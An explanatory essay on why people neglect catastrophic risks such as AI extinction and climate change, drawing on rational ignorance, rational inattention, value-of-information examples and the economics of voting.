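# Rational inattention and rational ignorance as reasons for ignoring catastrophic risks

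## What is the difference between ignoring a danger and avoiding it?

Rational ignorance and rational inattention are economic explanations for why people don't learn useful facts. A person is rationally ignorant when she doesn't learn something because she expects it to take more time, effort or money than it is worth. The American economist Anthony Downs developed this idea for voters in 1957. Rational inattention, a later theory by the economist Christopher Sims, holds that people can't take in all the information available to them, so they choose what to notice and how precisely. The same reasoning may apply to catastrophic risks, which could kill or permanently harm a large part of humanity, or even cause extinction. AI risk here means the risk that advanced AI causes such a catastrophe.

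These ideas are worth applying to catastrophes because people tell pollsters they are worried but do little about it. In April 2026, 66% of Americans were at least somewhat worried about global warming and 69% rarely or never discussed it with family and friends, according to *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), by the climate communication centres at Yale and George Mason universities. The centres' survey of registered voters for *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2025) found that 8% had contacted a government official about global warming in the past year. The gap looks similar for AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that people rank AI below war, climate change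 and unemployment as a problem, and that few ever search for "AI extinction".

Here, "neglect" means giving a danger less attention, learning or action than its size seems to call for, whatever the cause. Some of the gap between how worried people say they are and how they respond may be an illusion, since telling a pollster that one is worried takes no effort. The rest has several possible explanations.

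### Five reasons for skipping an article

Suppose a woman named Ruth sees a headline about AI and human extinction above a long article, and she scrolls on. Her behavior would look the same whatever her reason. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) describes nearly the same case, in which a person glances at a headline and leaves the article unread, and notes that this could be classed as either inattention or avoidance.

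She may not read the article because it would take an hour, including the background she would need to judge it, and she has other uses for that hour. This is a case of costly attention, since she has nothing against knowing what is in the article and would listen if a colleague summed it up in a minute.

Ruth may instead have the hour but not see what she would do with the knowledge, because her job, her savings and her vote would stay as they are. The problem is then low efficacy, which means her own action would do little to reduce the harm. She decides based on her perceived efficacy, her belief about how much her action would help, and that belief may be wrong. Whether the hour seems worth spending usually depends on efficacy, since she would more readily spend it on something that might save her life than on something useless.

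A third Ruth has never heard that anyone takes the subject seriously and assumes the headline belongs to a film review. Critics of Downs call this condition radical ignorance. A person in it does not know that there is something relevant to know, and so never chooses to stay ignorant. The philosopher Adam Gibbons, in *Political Ignorance is Both Rational and Radical*, gives the example of the academic literature on the Lockean proviso, a condition on the acquisition of property. Most people do not know this literature exists, so they have never decided against reading it.

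Specialists have such gaps too. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that advanced AI systems would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, which seems inconsistent with the table in the same paper.) About one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, so the figures are rough.

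Ruth may instead know the argument, have thought about it and not believe it, which is reasoned rejection. One ground for it, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls the Argument from Human Frailty, is that society can prevent the same disasters by guarding against reckless, unwise or malicious conduct among the people who build, sell, regulate and use the technology. Someone persuaded by this does not need to read an article about superintelligence. Among Field's experts, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 43% that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks. Yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about such risks, so a good many of the experts who agreed with either of the first two statements must also have agreed with this one. Evidently people can reject the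 argument to different degrees.

Lack of concern about a danger is also hard to separate from ignorance of it. Field's least concerned respondents were the least familiar with the safety concepts, and Field infers that teaching the concepts should come first. That may be right, but the causation could just as well run the other way, because a researcher who already thinks the danger is remote has little reason to learn the concepts.

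Finally, Ruth may scroll on because she would rather not know. She suspects that the article would frighten her or make her feel guilty about where she works. Trippenbach and colleagues explain part of the public's indifference by this kind of defensive avoidance. They draw on terror management theory from psychology, according to which people respond to reminders of death by pushing them away and defending their self-esteem and worldview.

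Golman and colleagues set two conditions for calling avoidance "active". The person must know that the information is available, and she must either have free access to it or be willing to decline it even if access were free. The second condition distinguishes avoiding from ignoring. On the standard economic view, information is valuable only if it leads to better decisions, so a person may disregard useless information but, except in strategic situations, never has a reason to give anything up to escape it. Suppose Ruth has not read an article about a danger, and could learn what it says without spending any time or effort. She would object if she had been avoiding the article, but not if she had only been ignoring it. This is hard to test on real people because learning nearly always takes some time or effort.

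Golman and colleagues exclude rational inattention from their study of active avoidance because attention spent on one thing is unavailable for another, so the information is not free. They also write that only a small fraction of failures to learn qualify as active avoidance, but they offer no count, so the remark is not a measurement. Still, it separates active avoidance from neglect due to limited attention or low efficacy, which the theories of rational ignorance and rational inattention address. How much neglect these theories explain depends on how much comes instead from radical ignorance, reasoned rejection and defensive avoidance.

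### What economists mean by "rational"

Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, treats "rational" as a synonym for "efficient", so calling Ruth's ignorance rational does not praise it or imply that she reached it by calculation. In a footnote, he warns against confusing this sense with the logical one or with the psychological one, "calculating or unemotional". In his book of the same year, *An Economic Theory of Democracy*, he adds that the word applies to a person's means and never to her ends. His example is a monk whose goal is the mystical contemplation of God. To reach it, the monk must purge his mind of logical thought, which is rational in the economist's sense and in hardly any other. Success does not determine whether an action was rational either, since careful planning sometimes does worse than luck.

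The book assumes that people pursue conscious goals, and critics have questioned whether ignorance can be rational if nobody consciously chose it. The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman objects that people who have never thought about the odds of their vote deciding an election cannot have stayed uninformed because of those odds. Gibbons answers that people often respond to incentives without deliberating, and that ignorance can be rational when it is such a response. I find it hard to see how else the idea could describe Ruth, who has calculated nothing but may well have read a dozen alarming articles, after which her life went on as before.

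 That habit is enough.

Without the requirement, almost any ignorance can pass for an unconscious response to low stakes, which makes the theory harder to refute. Downs similarly worried that if every aim counted, every act would be rational, so he allowed only economic and political aims. In his model, a man who prefers party A but votes for party B to prevent his wife's tantrums is irrational, even though he may be acting sensibly at home.

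The restriction matters because, once peace of mind counts as an aim, the Ruth who scrolls on to stay calm is being efficient too. Golman and colleagues see nothing inherently irrational in avoiding information that one suspects will undermine one's well-being. Calling a choice rational therefore doesn't distinguish the two cases. The difference is that the Ruth who ignores the article treats knowledge only as a guide to action, while the Ruth who avoids it finds knowing itself painful.

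Calling a choice "rational" also doesn't imply that its outcome is good for anyone else. Downs warns against assuming that what parties and voters do is socially optimal, and he describes becoming well informed as "collectively rational, but individually irrational".

### Expected value, public goods and free riding

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely an event is. Multiplying the worth of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results gives the expected value. A house worth $300,000 with a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down this year carries an expected loss of $300. The loss from a catastrophe is so large that even a small probability leaves a large expected loss. But Ruth's decision about the article depends instead on the expected gain from reading it. If nothing she could do afterwards would change the danger, that gain can be close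 to zero even when the expected loss from the danger is enormous.

A public good benefits everyone in a group once it exists, including those who contributed nothing, and one person can enjoy it without leaving less for the others. National defence is the usual example, and safety from a worldwide catastrophe has the same character. Free riding means enjoying such a good while leaving other people to provide it. Downs, who calls the benefits "indivisible", explains that if a person takes everyone else's behaviour as given, his own contribution is a burden to him but does not affect whether he receives the benefit, so he contributes as little as he can. When everyone reasons this way, nobody contributes and the good never appears.

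Governments commonly overcome this problem by taxing people. Downs thought compulsion would fail for political knowledge because it is hard to measure how well informed a citizen is, there is no agreed rule for how much she should know, and the harm of interfering in private life would probably outweigh the benefit of the knowledge.

Free riding and low efficacy are easily confused. Suppose an hour of Ruth's effort would reduce a danger by an amount worth one cent to each of 300 million people, including her. The hour would be worth $3 million in total, but only a cent to Ruth. If she decides not to spend the hour because she counts only her own share, she is free riding. Efficacy is low in the strict sense when the hour would achieve nothing for anybody. The difference matters to anyone who cares about strangers, because even a little concern for them would make the hour worth spending in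 the first case, but no amount would in the second.

### One act of neglect, several causes

People seldom have a single reason for leaving something undone. In the 2025 climate survey the Yale and George Mason researchers asked registered voters about barriers to contacting elected officials on global warming. The answers sort roughly into the reasons already described:

| What voters said | Share | Nearest reason for neglect |
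|---|---|---|
| It wouldn't make any difference | 67% | Low efficacy |
| Too busy | 48% | Costly attention |
| Too much effort | 47% | Costly attention |
| Don't know which officials to contact | 62% | Costly attention, or radical ignorance |
| It's not important | 42% | Reasoned rejection, perhaps |
| Would feel uncomfortable | 52% | Unclear |

The shares add up to far more than 100%, and at least 15% of these voters must have said both that contacting officials would make no difference and that they were too busy. The survey is an imperfect guide to ignorance because it concerns acting rather than learning, and because it is easy to agree with a ready-made excuse. The list also had no item such as "I would rather not think about it", so the survey was unlikely to detect defensive avoidance.

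Health research offers some evidence of how often people avoid information out of fear. Golman and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV. Of those who had taken a test, 18% never went back for the result, and 23% of those who stayed away said they did so out of fear. These self-reports may understate the role of fear. Golman and colleagues point out that a person who declines an expensive medical test can use the cost to justify, even to herself, a decision she made for other reasons.

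Gibbons argues that one person's ignorance can be partly rational and partly radical, and that only evidence can settle how common each kind is. The same is true of all the reasons listed. Ruth, for example, may find the article long, doubt that it would change anything, and feel a little relieved when it leaves the screen. The question is therefore how much neglect would disappear if learning took a minute, how much would disappear if people had something useful to do with what they learned, and how much would remain after both changes. The combined effect of the two changes may differ from the sum of their separate effects. If Ruth would read only an article that was both short and useful, neither change alone would get her to read it, but both together would.

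## When is it worth learning about a danger one cannot affect?

Ruth's doubt that the article would change anything has an exact counterpart in decision theory, the value of information. This is the payoff she can expect if she sees the information before choosing, minus the best payoff she can expect if she chooses now. The idea goes back to the statistician David Blackwell, who compared sources of information in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), and to the engineer Ronald Howard, who put a price on them in "Information Value Theory" (1966). In symbols:

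$$\text{Value of information} = \sum_s P(s)\,\max_a E[u(a,\theta)\mid s]\;-\;\max_a E[u(a,\theta)]$$

θ is the unknown state of the world (for example, whether a disaster is coming), s is a signal about it, a is an action and u is the payoff. E is the expected value, and "max" means that Ruth takes the action with the highest expected payoff. In the first term she chooses after seeing the signal, and in the second she chooses without seeing it.

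If no possible signal would change a person's choice, she acts the same with or without the information, so it is worth nothing to her. This holds however large the loss is, because her expected loss is the same whether or not she learns about the danger.

The value can't fall below zero either, since at worst she can disregard what she learns. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (De Lara, 2026) gives a short proof. Philosophers know a similar result as Good's theorem, from 1967, and *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the conditions it needs. One condition is that the person's choice doesn't affect which state of the world she is in, and this can fail in strategic situations.

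### A disaster, a forecast and a partial protection

Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of happening and would cost Ruth 100. Protection costs 5 and removes a share e of the loss, so e measures her efficacy. If she does nothing, her expected cost is 10. If she protects herself, her expected cost is 5 + 10(1 − e), or 15 − 10e. She could also consult a forecaster who knows for certain whether the disaster is coming. The table shows what the forecast is worth at three levels of efficacy.

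| Share of loss removed (e) | Best choice without the forecast | Expected cost without it | Expected cost with it | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.3 | Do nothing | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | Protect | 7 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

When e is 0.05 or less, protection saves at most 5 of the 100, which is no more than it costs. Ruth would gain nothing by buying it even if she knew the disaster was coming, so the forecast is worth 0.

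When e is between 0.05 and 0.5, protection is worth buying if the disaster is certain but not if its probability is 10%. Without the forecast, Ruth therefore goes unprotected. With it, she buys protection only when the disaster is coming, and saves 100e − 5. That happens one time in ten, so the forecast is worth 10e − 0.5.

When e is above 0.5, protection is worth buying at a 10% chance of disaster, so she buys it even without a forecast. A forecast lets her skip the expense in the nine cases out of ten when nothing happens, which is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. This figure doesn't depend on e, because she is protected either way when the disaster comes.

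Ruth would buy protection only if she thought the probability of the disaster was above 5/(100e), which is about 17% when e is 0.3. Her current estimate is 10%, so news is worth something to her if it could raise that estimate above 17%.

Most real information is less reliable than the forecaster. Suppose Ruth can only get a warning that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the disaster is coming. In 100 cases there would be 10 disasters, 8 of them with an alarm, and 18 false alarms. An alarm raises her estimate to 8 in 26, or about 31%. If e is 0.3, she would then act, and the warning is worth 1.1. If e is 0.1, she would have to be 50% sure before acting, so the warning is worth nothing, although a perfect forecast would still be worth 0.5. The lower a person's efficacy, the stronger the evidence has to be to be useful, and a single article about a catastrophic risk may well not be strong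 enough.

In this example, a larger loss is a better argument for buying protection than for finding out whether the disaster will happen. If the disaster would cost 100,000, protection pays for itself at 10% odds once it removes one part in 2,000 of the loss. The perfect forecast is still never worth more than 4.5. Anyone facing such a loss would buy the protection without it, so the forecast can at most save her from spending 5 unnecessarily.

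### "I can do nothing, so I need not know"

If a person's efficacy is low enough, the forecast is worthless to her, and one person's efficacy against a worldwide catastrophe is presumably tiny. The example therefore seems to justify a common excuse for ignoring such catastrophes. The inference is valid, but she may never have checked her belief that she can do nothing, and the example allows for only one action, taken by one person for her own benefit.

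Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 95% chance that the protection is useless and a 5% chance that it removes 80% of the original loss of 100. Her average e is 0.04, so the perfect forecast is still worth nothing. But finding out whether the protection works is worth 0.15, because there is a 5% chance that she would learn it does, buy it and gain 3. Learning both things is worth 0.375, which is more than the sum of their separate values. An article about what works might therefore be useful to Ruth in this case, but one arguing only that the disaster is likely would not.

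Unlike the forecast, knowledge of what works also becomes more valuable as the loss grows. Suppose Ruth can adopt only one of two measures against the loss of 100,000. One would prevent 80% of the loss and the other would prevent none of it, but she can't tell which is which. Learning the answer would be worth 4,000 to her.

People often can't say in advance what they would do with information. Sharot and Sunstein's *Would You Want to Know?* describes how Sharot, a neuroscientist, agreed at once to a broad genetic test during a pregnancy. Her doctor asked if she should first consider what she would do with the result. She had no idea, but she wanted it anyway. Her choice fits the standard economic view that information may turn out to be useful later.

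Information about a danger can also guide choices that don't affect the danger. Someone who expected a catastrophe within ten years might save less for retirement, change career or move house. Suppose Ruth could spend some of her savings early, which would gain her 3 if the disaster came and lose her 1 if it didn't. At 10% odds she would leave the money alone. With the perfect forecast she could spend it only when the disaster was coming, so the forecast is worth 0.3 to her even if protection is useless. De Lara proves a general version: every kind of information is at least as valuable in one decision problem as in a second exactly when the first amounts to the second plus a separate decision, with the payoffs added together. Each private choice that depends on the danger and doesn't interfere with the others therefore adds to the value of knowing about it.

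An extra option within the same decision can instead make information less valuable. *Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2022) gives the example of a doctor who can either leave an injured hand alone or put it in a cast. If a sprain and a break are equally likely, any evidence helps her choose. Suppose an insurer then also covers gentle exercises, which are worse than leaving the hand alone if it is sprained but better if it is broken. The doctor may choose the exercises as a compromise, and weak evidence no longer changes her decision. Adding surgery, which is best only when she is confident that the bone is out of place, doesn't reduce the value of evidence in this way. Similarly, a cheap precaution that is tolerable in most circumstances could give people something to do about a danger but less reason to learn about it.

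Bad news can help people plan their own lives even when they cannot prevent what is coming. In *Would You Want to Know?*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recalls that doctors found a fatal brain tumour in his father and expected him to live perhaps eighteen months. His mother decided not to tell her husband. Sharot and Sunstein suppose that she expected the news to hurt him and thought he could do little with it. He couldn't have done anything about the tumour, but a man who knows he has eighteen months left may want to spend them differently. How much such planning helps depends on the danger. If a catastrophe would reach everywhere, moving house is pointless, but saving less for old age might still make sense.

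Ruth could also pass the information on. If a friend has an efficacy of 0.3, the perfect forecast is worth 2.5 to the friend. If Ruth cares about the friend's losses as much as her own and thinks there is a one-in-five chance the friend would listen, the forecast is worth 0.5 to her. Passing it on helps only if the friend doesn't already know. When the information is a published article and the person who can act is an official with specialist advisers, Ruth probably has little new to tell the official.

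Small contributions can also add up, so what looks like low efficacy may be free riding. Suppose 1,000 people each stand to lose 100 in the same disaster, and each person who pays 5 removes a thousandth of everybody's loss. Ruth's payment would save her only 0.1, so the forecast is worthless to her if she counts only her own loss. But if all 1,000 agreed to pay whenever the forecaster predicted disaster, they would prevent the whole loss, and the forecast would be worth 4.5 to each of them. It would be worth as much to Ruth acting alone if she cared about everyone's losses equally, since her payment saves 100 in total when the disaster comes. Not every contribution adds up this smoothly, since a single vote almost never decides an election.

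Whether a person can do anything may also depend on what others have learned. Artemov and Pan (2026), in *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice*, study a game in which three students take turns choosing between two schools. School A has one place and pays 30 Australian dollars. School B has room for everyone and pays each student either 40 or 10 dollars, with equal chances. Students can pay to find out their own figure before choosing. An uninformed student prefers A, since B pays 25 dollars on average.

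The student at the front of the queue can always choose, so finding out is worth 5 to her. If she doesn't find out, she takes the place at A. The next student then has no choice, so information is worth nothing to him. If she finds out, there is an even chance that she prefers B, and information becomes worth 2.5 to him. His claim that he can do nothing is true only while the student ahead of him stays uninformed. Few of the 180 people who played the game saw this. Among those who knew their exact place in the queue and had someone ahead of them, 40% responded in the right direction when the others learned more.

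### Do people want news they cannot use?

People sometimes want information they cannot use, and some will pay for it. In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016) gave people even odds of winning 20 cents in each round of a game. While they waited for the result, participants watched five cards turn over. They could choose cards that revealed the outcome early, but did not change it, or cards that meant nothing. Participants chose the informative cards much more than half the time when these were free, and some still chose them when doing so took up to 5 cents out of a win. Across two experiments with 80 participants in all, people gave up nearly 3% of their available winnings.

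In *When knowledge hurts*, Bode, Sun and colleagues (2023) let forty participants choose whether to accept a painfully hot stimulus on the forearm to learn how much a coin flip had won them. They kept the winnings either way. Participants accepted even the most painful level in nearly half the rounds. They were also more willing to accept pain when the average prize was larger and when the two possible prizes were further apart. If people valued information only for its usefulness, neither should have mattered, because the information was equally useless whatever the stakes.

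Higher stakes can make people seek information more even after they have nothing left to win. Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021), in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, offered online workers a $2 bonus for solving three picture puzzles. Those who failed the last puzzle, and so had already lost the bonus, could click repeatedly to see its answer. They clicked 5.7 times on average in a group where most had failed only that bonus puzzle, and 4.3 times in a group where most had also failed an earlier one. *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking* reports a similar pattern among 38 players of a balloon-pumping game. After banking their winnings, they asked to see the balloon's limit in about half the rounds, and more often when each pump was worth more.

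Sharot and Sunstein (2020) propose in *How people decide what they want to know* that people consider how information would affect their actions, feelings and understanding of the world. They call these the instrumental, hedonic and cognitive value of information, and each can be positive or negative. The model behind the puzzle experiments also adds up three terms: instrumental value; curiosity, the gain from answering a question already on one's mind; and "motivated attention", the wish to dwell on good news and avoid thinking about bad news.

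Kelly and Sharot (2021), in *Individual differences in information-seeking*, tested the three-part division in five studies with 543 people. In the first study, participants imagined that friends and family had rated them on 40 traits, such as intelligence. For each trait, they said how much they wanted to see the rating, how useful it would be, how it would make them feel and how often they thought about the trait. The last three answers all helped to predict which ratings they wanted to see. Usefulness was the leading motive for 20% of participants, compared with 27.5% for feelings and about 26% for how often they thought about the trait. The rest had no clear leading motive. The shares could be quite different for dangers, which people can't judge as easily as their own character.

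Some of this demand may be practical. Bari and Gershman (2025), in *The Value of Non-Instrumental Information in Anxiety*, asked 227 people to imagine spending an hour in a locked room, after which they might win or lose $1,000. Participants generally wanted to know the outcome at the start of the hour, although they couldn't change it. Bari and Gershman explain this by planning: someone who knows that she will win can use the hour to decide what to do with the money, and someone who knows that she won't can skip that planning. This explanation would fit the theory that people value information only for its usefulness, but only if planning counts as a use. In that case, hardly any news about one's own future is useless, and learning about a catastrophe can be useful even to someone who can't prevent it.

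The experiments show that people want useless information, but not that they want it strongly. When Artemov and Pan told subjects that they had no chance of a place at School A, so the information couldn't affect their choice, about 17% were still willing to pay for it. For most subjects, then, usefulness predicted the decision fairly well when the information cost even a little. The lowest price was 20 cents, so some of the other 83% might have taken the information for free. Hypothetical questions like those about the locked room may also understate the demand if, in the words of the subtitle of *Metacognition of curiosity*, "People underestimate the seductive lure of non-instrumental information".

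It is also unclear how far these results apply to catastrophes. In the card and coin games, the worst outcome was a small prize or no prize. Participants in the locked-room study were more eager to hear about gains than about losses, and in the last of the puzzle paper's five experiments, people wanted their test results more when they expected good news. But Bennett and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred to get information about an electric shock they couldn't avoid early rather than late, so the prospect of bad news doesn't always deter people.

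Low efficacy therefore doesn't fully explain why people ignore a catastrophe. High stakes make people more curious about things they can't change, so anyone who relies on low efficacy must also explain why curiosity didn't lead people to learn anyway. Either fear of the answer or radical ignorance would explain it, since nobody is curious about a question she has never asked. Or Ruth may be a little curious, but not enough to spend an hour reading. The card players got a certain answer within twenty seconds, whereas Ruth could read the whole article and still not know whether the catastrophe will happen.

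## Why would a voter stay uninformed when the stakes are enormous?

One way Ruth can act on a worldwide danger is to vote for the party that would deal with it better, which takes her about an hour every few years. But she would first have to find out which party that is, and Downs argued that this isn't worth the effort, however much she stands to lose.

### The return on political information

What Ruth gets in return for her time is the gain from voting "correctly", which for Downs means voting for the party that would really do the most for her. She collects this gain only if her vote is pivotal, meaning that it changes which side wins. Otherwise the same government takes office whatever she does, and she might as well have voted "incorrectly". Downs argues in words, but his reasoning amounts to a product:

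$$\text{Return on study} = \Delta q \times p \times D$$

D is what the better party's victory is worth to Ruth, p is the chance that her vote is pivotal, and Δq is how much studying raises her chance of picking the better party.

Downs concedes that p, the chance that one vote decides the election, is not zero. But voting is so easy that millions of people do it, which usually makes p so small that he calls the voter's return "infinitesimal", "no matter how tremendous a loss" the wrong party would cause her. That is a strong claim, because a large enough loss D should make up for any p above zero.

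A voter who thinks only of herself has little reason to study, even when the stakes are enormous. Suppose Ruth has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election, and one party would adopt a policy that cuts her risk of dying in a catastrophe by one percentage point. She values her life at $10 million, a little more than the roughly $7 million that the American government will spend to save one, according to 80,000 Hours' *If you care about social impact, why is voting important?* The policy is then worth $100,000 to her. Even if studying changed her vote from certainly wrong to certainly right, the expected return would be one ten-millionth of that, or one cent. The most Ruth can lose is her life, and if the policy saved her from certain death, a correct vote would still be worth only a dollar. If her time is worth $25 an hour, that covers less than three minutes of reading.

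Downs expects even a rationally ignorant voter to pick up some "free" information through small talk, the newspaper at the barber's and the radio in the car. Absorbing it takes time, but Downs doesn't count this as time spent on voting, since she would spend it anyway. Whether she has heard of a danger therefore depends on whether other people bring it up. Some of them have an interest in what she concludes, such as the "persuaders" Downs describes, who give undecided voters only the facts that favour their own side.

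He also lists four reasons why a rational person might learn more than the stream provides. She may enjoy being well informed, expect a very close race, want to influence how other people vote, or need the information to lobby the government. Persuading others wouldn't help Ruth much if she is selfish, because even bringing a thousand voters round to the better party would raise her return to only roughly $10. Lobbying is different because it doesn't depend on a tie, and Downs thinks people with a strong interest in one policy have good reason to be well informed about it.

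He calls any further study "a sheer waste of resources" for everyone else, and the resulting free riding can be very expensive. Suppose 300 million people each stood to gain $100,000 from the policy, and the better party would be sure to win if each spent a week, worth $1,000, finding out which party it was. Together they would spend $300 billion to gain $30 trillion, but each of them, acting alone, would spend $1,000 to gain a cent at most.

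### Voting for other people's benefit

The one-cent return counts only Ruth's own benefit. Downs's theory doesn't require this, since *An Economic Theory of Democracy* explicitly "leaves room for altruism" and a person may count another's benefit as her own. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007) build on this in *Voting as a Rational Choice*. If Ruth cares about her fellow citizens, D includes what they gain, so it grows with the population, while her chance of deciding the election shrinks. As Science News' *Counting how votes count* explains, the argument depends on which changes faster. If each vote is a tenth as likely to be pivotal in a country with ten times as many people, the two effects cancel out, and a vote is worth as much in the large country as in the small one.

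Suppose the policy also cuts the risk of death by one percentage point for 300 million other people, and Ruth values a dollar of benefit to a stranger at some fraction of a dollar of benefit to herself. In the table, the chance that her vote is pivotal is still 1 in 10 million.

| Weight on a stranger's welfare | Value of voting correctly instead of incorrectly | Value of study that makes a correct vote 10 percentage points likelier |
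|---|---|---|
| None | 1 cent | 0.1 cents |
| 1 in a million | $3 | 30 cents |
| 1 in 10,000 | $300 | $30 |
| 1 in 100 | $30,000 | $3,000 |
| Equal to her own | $3 million | $300,000 |

If studying the issue takes a voter a week and costs her $1,000, staying uninformed stops being rational once she weighs strangers' benefits at about 1/300 of her own, meaning she would give up $1 to bring them $300 in benefits. Many people who give to charity would probably give up $1 even if it brought strangers less than that.

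The 10 percentage points are a guess, and there is reason to keep it low. In a close race, about half the other voters prefer the other side, and some of them have also studied the question. 80,000 Hours notes that a voter who is 75% sure they picked the better candidate achieves half as much as one who is certain, because being 50% sure is no better than tossing a coin. If a week's study improved Ruth's odds by only one point, she would need a weight of 1 in 30 for the study to be worthwhile.

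Most people vote without studying much, and altruism can explain this as long as the stakes are ordinary. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, replying to Friedman in Cato Unbound's *Why Ignorant Voting is Rational* (2013), argues that voting makes sense for someone who is at least mildly altruistic, finds voting cheap and sees a significant difference between the candidates. But this person wouldn't pay the much higher cost of becoming well informed. (Friedman had asked in Cato Unbound's *Ignorance Yes, Rational No* (2013) why people would vote at all if they thought their votes inconsequential.)

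Somin's reasoning works with plausible numbers. Suppose everyone would be $100 better off if the better party won, Ruth gives strangers a twentieth of the weight she gives herself, and the information she picks up for free already makes her 75% likely to choose correctly. Voting is then worth about $37 to her, which is more than the hour it takes is worth. A week of study that raised her chance of choosing correctly to 85% would add $15, which is less than the week is worth to her, so she votes but doesn't study.

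If each person stands to gain $100,000 instead of $100, the same week of study is worth $15,000 to the voter. So for a voter with the mild altruism that Somin assumes, ignorance is rational in an ordinary election but irrational when the stakes are a thousand times as high. Rational ignorance can explain the neglect of a catastrophe only if study isn't worth the time for some other reason.

People's concern for others may not grow in proportion to the number of people affected, though the table assumes it does. With a weight of 1 in 100, Ruth would value the strangers' combined gain at $300 billion, or three million times her own gain from the policy. Few people care about strangers that much. Suppose instead that she would give up at most $200,000 to secure the policy for everyone else, and that this limit reflects how much she cares and not just how much she owns. Their gain then adds only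 2 cents to the value of a correct vote. The calculation by Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan applies to a person who cares twice as much when twice as many people are at risk. Gelman (2024), in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, doesn't claim that such calculations are the reason people vote. He and his colleagues argue only that voting can be rational for someone who cares about others, when the stakes are high and the race looks close.

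Somin (2010) argues in *Deliberative Democracy and Political Ignorance* that even a person who always put others first would not spend much time studying politics in order to vote, because she could do more good by giving time or money to charity. The philosopher Christopher Freiman similarly advises in Bet On It's *A Quick Argument Against Voting* that most people should move their time from politics to more effective private altruism.

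How much Ruth cares about strangers doesn't affect this comparison, because strangers benefit either way. 80,000 Hours supposes, for the sake of argument, that the best charity turns $1 into something worth $100 to other people. If Ruth worked for the week and donated the $1,000, she would do $100,000 worth of good. In the catastrophe example, studying for the week does more, an expected $300,000 worth. It would do less than donating if the policy were worth less than about $33,000 to each person, or if her chance of deciding the election were below 1 in 30 million. In the election with $100 at stake for each person, studying does only $300 worth of good, so Somin's conclusion is clearly right.

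A week may also be far too short. Freiman, quoted in Econlib's *Freiman How Is Voting Like the SAT*, compares voting to the SAT, the American college entrance test. A student sits the test in a few hours, but answering the questions with care takes much more work. If Ruth needed a thousand hours to judge the parties properly, the cost would be $25,000, more than the $15,000 the study would be worth to her.

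However, Ruth may not need to study at all. 80,000 Hours suggests asking a bright friend who shares one's values and follows politics, or checking which candidate the rest of the world prefers. Somin doubts that shortcuts work for people who know very little. For example, voters who judge a government by results have to know which results it could control. But asking a friend takes only a few minutes, and in the catastrophe example even a small improvement in Ruth's odds of choosing the better candidate would justify that time. The effort of becoming informed therefore doesn't easily explain why an altruist wouldn't do even this.

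### Is the race close, and is the policy on the ballot?

Statisticians have used polls and past elections to estimate the chance that a single vote will decide an election. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) puts the chance a week before the 2008 presidential election at about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, and at 1 in 60 million for the average American voter. *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* also gives a chance of about 1 in 10 million for close national elections such as the one in 1992, though it varies roughly tenfold among states.

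In safe states, the chance that one vote decides the election is close to zero. 80,000 Hours cites a model that puts it at 1 in 100 trillion for California, but warns that such a small figure means little. At those odds, a correct vote on the catastrophe policy would be worth only 30 cents to someone who cared about every stranger as much as herself. According to 80,000 Hours, about 80% of Americans eligible to vote live in states that can't plausibly decide the presidency. Downs's conclusion therefore holds for most eligible voters in presidential elections, even if they are altruists.

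The philosopher Jason Brennan gave a far lower figure for American presidential elections in general, about 1 in 10 to the power of 2,659. Ord, in *Casting the Decisive Vote*, traces this to an assumption that each voter independently picks one candidate with a probability of exactly 50.5%. With more than a hundred million voters, that candidate's share would be almost exactly 50.5%, and a tie would be next to impossible. But nobody knows the split beforehand. Ord also mentions the 1985 election in the Australian state of Victoria, which had about 2.5 million voters. One more vote in a single province would have decided control of the state's upper house.

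Ord derives a minimum for two-candidate elections by simple majority from one main assumption, that the forecast has a single peak: some vote share is the likeliest, and other shares become less likely the further they are from it. The peak can lie on only one side of an even split. On the other side, results become more likely the closer they are to a tie, so a tie is at least as likely as any result there. That side contains half the possible results. It also has a total probability at least as large as the underdog's chance of winning, since it consists of the results in which either the underdog or the favourite wins. Dividing this probability by the number of results gives:

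$$p \geq \frac{2 \times \text{the underdog's chance of winning}}{\text{number of voters}}$$

Ord's formula gives a minimum chance that one vote decides an election. With a million voters and an underdog who has a 10% chance of winning, that minimum is 1 in 5 million. It is far lower in California, where the underdog has almost no chance. Gelman points out that about 20 million people vote there, but the chance of a tie is much less than 1 in 20 million. In a presidential election, the formula covers only the voter's own state, so the (already small) result must be multiplied by the chance that the state decides the national result.

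People also object that one vote never decides an election, because courts and recounts settle the close ones. Ord and 80,000 Hours both answer that an extra vote can still help a candidate win, avoid or survive a recount. The vote then slightly changes a candidate's chances at many vote totals instead of deciding the election at one, and its expected effect is about the same.

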